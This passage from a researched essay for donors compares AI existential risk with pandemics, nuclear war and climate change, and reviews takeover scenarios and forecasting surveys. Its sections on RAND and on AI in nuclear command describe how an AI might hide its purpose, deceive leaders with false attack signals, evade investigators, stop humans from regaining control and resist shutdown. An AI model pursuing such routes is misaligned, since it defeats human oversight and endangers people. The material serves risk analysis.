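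Others deny that an empty or inhuman future would be a loss. Thorstad mentions philosophers who hold that creating happy people does not make the world better, and others who fear that future generations would suffer. Either view gives much less reason to mourn the generations who would never exist. But a violent takeover would also kill people alive now, which is terrible on nearly any view, and good lives for the successors would not undo that harm.

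How AI successors come to power may also matter. Future AI systems may be capable of suffering and may have a just claim to political rights, and Carlsmith allows that sharing power with them could turn out to be right. But people should be able to make that choice knowingly, and no one can currently tell with any reliability which AI systems deserve moral concern.

A donor who is unsure about the premise can assign it a probability. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI successors' future would be as good as humanity's, and a 70% chance that it would be worth nothing. Disempowerment would then carry an expected loss of 70% of the value of humanity's future, so a 5.4% chance of it would be equivalent to a 3.8% chance of losing everything, compared with 5.1% on Carlsmith's figures. The estimate falls tenfold only if the donor is about 90% sure that the successors would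 do as well as people, and no one yet knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious.

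## How AI compares and overlaps with pandemics and nuclear war

An AI takeover could deprive humanity of its future without killing many people. Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change could do so only by killing everyone or leaving survivors who never rebuilt. Whether they could do that depends mostly on what happens to the people hardest to reach, such as islanders and others who can live for years without outside supplies.

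### Who would survive

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, according to Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people. To reduce the population to 5,000, a disaster would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million people. Small groups scattered across the world could still die out one by one. But Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse with no eventual recovery is possible but extremely improbable.

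In the worst scenarios for nuclear war, most of the victims die of hunger. As *Public health and nuclear winter* explains, burning cities can send smoke into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. The smoke spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years, so temperatures drop and crops fail. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites one team's estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and a war between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Another team predicts less soot and milder effects.

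Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided on the question. Better climate models would settle only part of the disagreement. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the most uncertainty at the start and end of the causal chain, in how the fires burn and what they emit, and in how ecosystems and societies respond.

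Even under the estimate of 5 billion deaths, about 3 billion people would survive. Some would live in places that cool less. Climate modeling cited in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* suggests that nations such as Australia and New Zealand might suffer less than those on the northern continents. Large islands can also close their borders, but *No Place to Hide?* warns that fuel and medicine can quickly run short on islands that don't produce their own. The toll over the following decades would depend heavily on whether people could switch to crops and other foods that need less sun and warmth, which *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* covers.

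The share of humanity a pathogen kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of infected people who die. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a thousand would leave 8 million survivors. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

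Engineered organisms might escape the limits on natural ones. People isolate themselves only once they know about a danger, so a pathogen that caused no symptoms for a long time could infect most of humanity before anyone closed a border. Mirror bacteria, a more exotic worry, would be synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because the bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. An organism that could spread through soil and crops might reach communities that no infected traveler visited.

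Climate change seems more likely to leave a refuge. Vermeer expects people to move as the planet warms, to the poles if necessary. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, but that scientists have not ruled out some extreme possibilities. In one model, very high carbon dioxide levels broke up a type of low cloud and added another 8°C of warming. Some researchers call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", so the low estimates of extinction risk from climate change rest partly on a lack of research.

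### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In the RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and two colleagues examined whether AI could use these threats to kill everyone. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for such a scenario. They considered only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilization that left survivors as extinction.

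| Scenario | Main obstacle | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and dispersed for existing arsenals | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | The team could not rule extinction out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Someone might notice the manufacture of the gases | A real extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

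For the nuclear scenario, the team imagined an AI system launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Even that many would be too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The heating scenario involves gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, which persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which covers an analysis of scenarios despite its headline, quotes the researchers as admitting that the heating scenario was a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. The study is therefore less reassuring than the usual summary that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone.

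Vermeer thinks an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its purpose, and a way to keep running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

An AI system could meet the requirement for an objective without valuing extinction for its own sake. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes one that sees human oversight as an obstacle to some other goal and alters the environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether people survive. The system would still have to conceal a project that people would try to stop, which is why the RAND team thinks none of its scenarios could happen by accident.

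The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) criticized the study, mainly on the grounds that conquerors rarely need to kill many people. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

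This is a fair reply to anyone who cites RAND to dismiss existential risk in general, because the study left out every outcome with survivors. But a takeover is existential only if nobody can ever reverse it, and Rotterdam is poor evidence that control would last. Germany already had a much stronger army in the country, and the Allies defeated Germany within five years.

The Observatory also points out that an advanced AI system need not limit itself to three methods. No study of a few scenarios could exclude all the others. But a funder cannot judge how probable an unknown method is just from knowing that one is possible.

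### Does planning make AI different in kind?

Planning matters most at the end of these scenarios. A pathogen stops spreading when it runs out of people to infect, so a community that isolates itself early enough may be safe. An AI system could search for that community and attack it by other means. It could also combine threats that would each leave survivors if used alone. The RAND researchers note that an engineered pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the remaining population centers.

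Human attackers can plan too, and a few have wanted to kill nearly everyone. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, aimed to wipe out humanity except for its own several thousand members. It tried to weaponize anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks. If it had fully succeeded, the surviving members would have numbered about as many people as Vermeer thinks the species needs to survive. Human attackers also have to eat and breathe, so those who made the Earth uninhabitable would die with everyone else. An AI system would not share those needs, but this difference matters only once an attack is close to killing everyone.

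An AI system needs things like electricity, spare parts and repairs. The RAND team expects the infrastructure that AI depends on today to shut down if enough people die, so a system that killed its maintainers too early would destroy itself. This protection will weaken as machines take over the maintenance. Other RAND researchers warn that a software update could one day put millions of robots under the control of hostile AI.

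This dependence, while it lasts, protects people better against extinction than against takeover. An AI system that needs power-plant workers has a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them free. People could use the dependence as leverage by cutting off the power, but only if they recognized the danger and could act together.

So the difference between an AI system and a human attacker depends partly on how far the system can operate without people.

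### Track records, warnings and second attempts

Pandemics have the longest track record of the three. Nuclear weapons have killed people in only one war, and nobody has observed a nuclear winter. No AI system has taken over a country, so forecasts of a takeover rely on expert judgment and argument, as do forecasts about mirror bacteria. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review suggests that the important divide is between natural hazards and new technologies. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometer wide, but no comparable data exist for any technology that people haven't built yet.

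Outbreaks usually give warning because people fall ill, although a pathogen with a long incubation period could spread unnoticed. Nuclear crises are often visible but may leave leaders only minutes to decide. Tests of AI systems, including Mythos 5, have already produced warning signs, though these may become rarer as systems get better at avoiding detection. A virus can also escape detection, but an AI system might do so by reading the investigators' plans.

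No one could learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, but people can learn from smaller failures that come first. Disease outbreaks and AI failures both come in many sizes, so both offer chances to learn, whereas nobody can rehearse a nuclear winter. It is harder to know how far the lessons apply to more dangerous cases. A safeguard that works on AI systems weaker than their overseers may fail on stronger ones, just as experience with natural diseases may be a poor guide to engineered ones.

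After a takeover, AI systems might actively prevent people from regaining control. Survivors of a pandemic or nuclear war would face terrible conditions, but the virus or the weather could not deliberately stop them from rebuilding. This difference is a better argument for AI's uniqueness than the number of people it might kill, because it explains how a catastrophe with billions of survivors could still be permanent.

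### AI as an amplifier

AI could also affect human survival mainly by making the older threats worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the full report on the roundtables that Kellett summarized, uses a standard formula from national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in technology and institutions, and consequence is the harm that follows. AI may increase all three by helping attackers, adding opaque systems in which errors can go unnoticed, and leaving less time to respond. Because the factors multiply, raising each by half would make the risk about 3.4 times as large.

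Improvements also multiply. If AI doubled the threat from pathogens but also helped defenders halve society's vulnerability to them, the risk would not change. The formula helps identify where AI affects risk, but it can't show that the overall effect is bad.

The Federation of American Scientists also treats AI as more than an amplifier. *Converging Risks* describes three views of AI. On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped. On the "normal technology" view, it spreads through imperfect institutions somewhat as electricity did. On the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become actors with motives of their own. The report relies mostly on the second and third views. It concedes that the formula's terms overlap on the third view, because weak oversight of an AI system could turn that system into a threat.

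In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes by how quickly they happen. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions build up until society collapses. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each individual emission seems minor.

Kasirzadeh illustrates how such a collapse might happen with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated media have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Each problem might be manageable alone, but together they make one another harder to deal with.

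The scenario is better at explaining how a collapse could start than why it would be permanent. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers total extinction very hard to bring about, even for several threats in combination, and people in remote places could survive the breakdown of a highly connected society. The accumulative path is therefore a convincing account of a global catastrophe, but an existential one would require something more, such as a dictatorship that nobody could remove or a second disaster that the survivors could not withstand.

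Kasirzadeh's distinction between sudden and gradual risks is also separate from the question of whether AI only amplifies other threats. A plague made with AI as only a tool could be sudden, and AI systems that pursued power for themselves could gain it slowly.

#### An AI-assisted pathogen

The amplifier view fits biological weapons well. Governments ran programs to develop them long before modern AI, and an attacker still has to obtain, process and release a pathogen as well as design it. AI can help with the parts that require knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that the models of the time could guide motivated users in developing such weapons.

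Suppose that 1,000 people could carry out an attack unaided, and that AI raises the number to 10,000. If the same small fraction of them want to, there will be about ten times as many attacks. That would greatly increase the risk of a global catastrophe, but it might increase the risk of extinction much less, since even many ordinary attacks could leave isolated communities unharmed. AI adds most to extinction risk if it helps the most skilled attackers make something worse than they could alone.

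The amplifier view no longer applies if an AI system forms the plan itself and hires or deceives people to do the laboratory work. The disease and the vaccine might be the same as in an attack planned by people. But police looking for people with murderous intentions could miss the plot, because the people involved might not know what they were working on.

#### AI in nuclear command

The RAND researchers considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately add AI to its decision-making. An AI system could deceive leaders with persuasive messages about an adversary or with false technical data, such as signals of an attack. Or it could gain unauthorized control of the weapons through computer networks. AI is clearly just an amplifier only in the first case. Deception could come from people using AI or from an AI system with its own aims, and unauthorized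 control would make the system an attacker.

In another study, RAND researchers judged that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight provides a further check. These are good reasons, but they depend partly on people staying in charge. An official who trusts a computer's warning too readily, or has too little time to question it, provides much less oversight than one would expect from the procedure.

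Donors could disagree about how much it matters if AI makes nuclear war more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major nuclear war this century, and a 1% chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is then 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of war to 15%, the existential risk rises to only 0.15%. But if a typical war would kill 2 billion people, the same change adds 100 million expected deaths. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today would consider that a huge increase, while one who gives only to prevent existential catastrophe might put the money elsewhere.

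### Where to count an AI-assisted pandemic

An AI-assisted pandemic is both an AI risk and a pandemic risk, so total AI risk and total pandemic risk are hard to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that the existential risk this century is 1% from pandemics without AI, 2% from AI-assisted pandemics and 3% from AI takeover. Treated as separate outcomes, these add up to 6%.

If an analyst counts AI-assisted pandemics as AI risk, AI accounts for 5% and pandemics for 1%. If the analyst counts them as pandemic risk, each accounts for 3%. The underlying forecasts are the same in both cases, so the claim that AI is the most probable source of existential catastrophe may depend partly on how analysts classify risks that involve both.

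There is no single correct way to divide the 2% risk from AI-assisted pandemics, because those catastrophes need both causes. Preventing every AI contribution would remove 5 percentage points of risk, assuming the attackers didn't succeed by other means, and preventing every pandemic would remove 3. Both figures are correct, but their sum of 8% exceeds the total risk because it counts AI-assisted pandemics twice. Splitting the 2% equally, which gives AI 4% and pandemics 2%, avoids double-counting but doesn't show what any particular project would achieve for a funder.

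AI risks are often hard to assign to a single category. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into one category. Critch and Tsimerman describe their five categories as exhaustive, meaning that any event that kills nearly everyone falls into at least one of them, and possibly more than one.

Labels also distort estimates of neglectedness. Suppose pandemic work receives ten times as much money as AI work. Relative to its risk, AI then looks fifty times as neglected as pandemics if AI risk is counted as 5% and pandemic risk as 1%, but only ten times as neglected if the two risks are counted as equal.

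Funders can avoid these problems by estimating what each project would do to the total risk, and at what cost. Here are three imaginary projects that cost $100 million each:

| Project | Risk it reduces | Effect on total risk | Cost per 0.1 point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection of outbreaks | A tenth of all pandemic risk (3%) | 0.3 points | $33 million |
| Safeguards against AI help with pathogens | A fifth of AI-assisted pandemic risk (2%) | 0.4 points | $25 million |
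| Research on preventing takeover | A tenth of takeover risk (3%) | 0.3 points | $33 million |

On these numbers, the safeguards are the best purchase for either an AI budget or a biosecurity budget. Labeling each risk as "AI" or "biosecurity" could easily hide this. A biosecurity program that left AI-assisted pandemics to the AI program would credit outbreak detection with only 0.1 points, a third of its real effect. If the AI program counted only takeover risk, it would give the safeguards no credit, and the cheapest way to reduce the risk might go unfunded.

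The funder also has to account for overlap when supporting more than one project. Once the safeguards have cut the risk from AI-assisted pandemics from 2% to 1.6%, earlier detection has less risk left to reduce, so it removes 0.26 percentage points instead of 0.3. Together, the two projects would reduce the total risk by 0.66 points, not 0.7.

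## Probability estimates for AI and other threats

The percentages in those examples were invented. Researchers have published real estimates for most of the same threats, but for different outcomes and deadlines. For AI, the median estimates of the most and least worried groups differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Ord's table and the forecasting tournament

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years at 10% from AI, about 3% from engineered pandemics, and 0.1% each from nuclear war and climate change. These were one philosopher's judgments from before ChatGPT existed, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

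Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with records of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. From June to October 2022, both groups made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations of the forecasts.

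Accuracy is hard to reward when nobody will know the answer until 2100, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Participants also predicted what the other forecasters would say and scored well if they came close. The rationale is that people who think carefully will tend to reach similar answers, so predicting the group can substitute for predicting the outcome. But the method also rewards familiarity with the other forecasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small circle who often discuss forecasts with one another.

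The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' medians appear here beside Ord's figures.

| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
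| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

Ord estimated that AI poses three times the existential risk of engineered pandemics and a hundred times that of nuclear war. The superforecasters also considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, about five times as likely as nuclear war. But they considered nuclear war the most likely cause of a catastrophe, nearly twice as likely as AI. Their forecasts therefore give a donor who cares mainly about people alive today more reason to fund work on nuclear war, and a donor who gives only to prevent extinction more reason to fund work on AI.

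The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every threat, and the gap was widest for AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 12% chance of catastrophe. Nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, so the AI experts' estimate for their own field was only 1.5 times as high. The institute's research director said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%.

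Ord and the superforecasters differ more on engineered pathogens than on AI. His figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times theirs, and his figure for AI is 26 times theirs, while on nuclear war they nearly agree. Part of the gap arises because Ord also counts a collapse or dystopia that leaves many people alive. The pathogen figures also received less scrutiny, because the teams never debated them. The institute asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament because its funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

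None of the tournament's figures measures the risk of AI takeover. If AI systems took permanent control but left most people alive, that would count as neither an extinction nor a catastrophe under these definitions. Quoting 0.38% as the superforecasters' estimate of existential risk from AI therefore leaves out the outcome that many researchers fear most.

The institute also asked participants how they would spend money to reduce existential risks. Both groups allotted more of an extra $10,000 to AI than to anything else. When the superforecasters were asked to allocate $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, they ended up putting nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar attributes the difference to their seeing AI as underfunded at the margin. So even people who put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1% may think the next dollar should go to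 reducing AI risk.

### Newer surveys and panels

Most headlines about what AI researchers believe come from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 responses of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5% or more.

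The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was one of the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions assume the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk. A researcher who has never thought about extinction may enter a small round number when asked for its probability, just to give an answer.

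O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *What are AI researchers worried about?* by asking an open question. In the summer of 2024, they asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

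This 3% and the 5% from the earlier survey measure different things. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation, because misinformation is already happening. The answers to the open question show that few AI researchers thought first of existential risk in 2024, though fewer than 8% of the people invited completed the survey. Researchers may feel differently now, because respondents answered before AI agents were in wide use.

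The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up to question AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters regularly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's May and June estimates of the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, again defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel made separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

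The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For rapid progress, the same experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. AI would then be about twice as likely to cause a catastrophe as all other threats combined. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to about 30%, which may or may not make it the largest single threat. After the progress of 2026, the slow scenario looks hard to believe, so the rapid figures deserve more weight now than when the panel gave them.

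Some of that two thirds depends on how the experts classified risks. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave AI a smaller share thought that the other threats were large enough on their own. The same problem arises with an AI-assisted pandemic, and the panel's answers do not settle whether to count one under AI or under pandemics.

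People who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people at a conference for leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The organizers acknowledge that people tend to join this field because they already think the risk is high. One critic complained that the organizers had also invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, which in his view covers perhaps 30% of serious thinking on the subject. The median is weak evidence about the actual risk, though it summarizes this group's views well.

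Several respondents separated disempowerment from extinction. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. This matches the earlier doubt about whether replacement by AI would be a catastrophe. Two people who both answered "25%" may therefore disagree about how much value is at stake.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Median |
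|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | About 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

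Some people think the danger could come much sooner than 2100. In a comment on the survey of safety leaders, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and would have a 25% chance of leading to extinction within 300 years. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives a roughly 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

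Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. Christiano's experience makes this worth taking seriously, but it is one person's judgment, and listeners could take "high" to mean 10% or 60%. It should carry less weight than a panel's median and should not be averaged with one.

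### Eight weeks of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion in the tournament, neither experts nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. Some readers blamed the format, because the superforecasters had dozens of other questions to answer and perhaps few of them had met a good advocate of the case for AI risk.

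The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and AI as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two sides read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarize the other's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for the study, and its staff suggested many of the worried participants.

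Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined narrowly as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left people numerous and prosperous would not have counted.

The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little to do with that modest fall, since three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

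Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. When the researchers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%. This suggests the two sides weren't mainly disagreeing about whether a few people would survive.

The researchers also looked for cruxes, which are questions that people could answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Participants and staff came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

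Even a good crux might move a skeptic only a little. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a question about as informative as the better ones they found. A skeptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks some alarming discovery has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. Waiting until 2030 therefore probably won't settle the matter for funders.

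The two sides would also respond to different evidence. For the worried participants, the questions most likely to change their minds were mostly about progress in alignment research. Skeptics would change their minds most if AI systems were seen to seek power harmfully, or if people developed new lethal technologies. Most skeptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments. The July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, is closer to the evidence skeptics wanted than any theorem about reward functions, although the model was pursuing a task that people had set.

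The two groups disagreed much less over a longer period. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. The groups differed over when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

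The label "skeptic" can mislead, since several of the skeptics said that even a 1% risk was far too high. A funder who agrees with them about timing but cares about the distant future may still have reason to fund slow, basic work on AI, though perhaps not this decade.

The two groups' forecasts rested on different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups were drawing comparisons with the past, and further discussion would not show which comparison is right.

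### Underestimated progress

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check some of the tournament's forecasts, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. AI had advanced faster than either experts or superforecasters expected. On three standard AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters 10%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

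AI and climate specialists both expected faster progress in their own fields than superforecasters did. The AI specialists proved more accurate than the superforecasters, but on climate technology the specialists did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. The AI results alone therefore don't show that superforecasters are too conservative about technology in general, or that funders should listen to specialists instead.

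Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the average individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change. Most important for funders, people who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than people who did badly, so nobody can yet use the track record to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

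The surprises about AI still matter because the superforecasters' low estimates rested partly on the belief that very capable AI was far off. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median forecast of 0.225% in the tournament for extinction from AI by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labor, arrived by 2070, their median rose to 1%. If AI could cause extinction only in that case, the two figures would imply about a 22% chance of AGI by 2070 (0.225% divided by 1%).

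Few forecasters would now put the chance of AGI by 2070 as low as 22%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster thought it 80% likely that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and if so, expected this by 2047. The panel used a weaker definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work. If the chance of AGI by 2070 is 60% rather than 22%, the superforecasters' own reasoning gives an extinction risk of at least 0.6%, nearly three times the original figure. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate surveys, but it is still far below the worried group's 20%, so being wrong about the speed of AI accounts for only a small part of the gap.

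Even recent forecasts have tended to lag behind AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, arrived in November 2026. The proof doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but the typical expert had thought it quite possible that such a result would come only after 2040.

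Forecasters may not have underestimated the danger of AI as much as they underestimated its progress. More capable AI brings the early premises of Carlsmith's argument closer to being true, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will seek power or whether people could stop them. Skeptics who were wrong about AI's progress in mathematics might still be right about those two questions.

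### What the disagreement is about

Worried people and skeptics can disagree even after weeks of discussion. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues pointed to differences in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in what they want. The researchers counted root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. Because people talk about some things more than others, the researchers also calculated how many disagreements of each kind to expect if they arose in proportion to the premises people used.

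| Kind of premise | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is or was true | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

Two thirds of the disagreements about existential risk were about causes or forecasts. The most common argument among the pessimists was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for people. Optimists most often replied that nobody had a credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Some added that people design AI rather than leaving it to evolve, so it would lack the drives that might make it dangerous.

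The software can detect disagreements about values. When the researchers applied it to arguments about AI companions, a third of the disagreements were about values. Rosenberg and colleagues, using a completely different method, had also traced the dispute mainly to expectations about the future.

The 209 conclusions have weaknesses besides coming from a single podcast. Most guests were explaining their views to a friendly interviewer, not defending them against an opponent. The episodes also run from 2018 to 2026, so the software could pair a remark about the AI of 2019 with one about the AI of 2025 and record a disagreement, when the two speakers might have agreed about the same systems.

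Language models did nearly all the analysis, working from summaries written by other language models. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which is reassuring about the extraction. Judging whether a disagreement is about causes or values is harder than extracting arguments. The thousands of comparisons also reuse the same 209 conclusions, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would.

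Even if the finding is right, research may not bring the two sides to agreement in time to inform next year's budget. How a superintelligent system would behave is a factual question, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle it.

### Are these numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, especially if the restrictions are burdensome. A probability of extinction could be such a reason only if there were grounds for trusting it, and they argue that all three possible grounds are missing.

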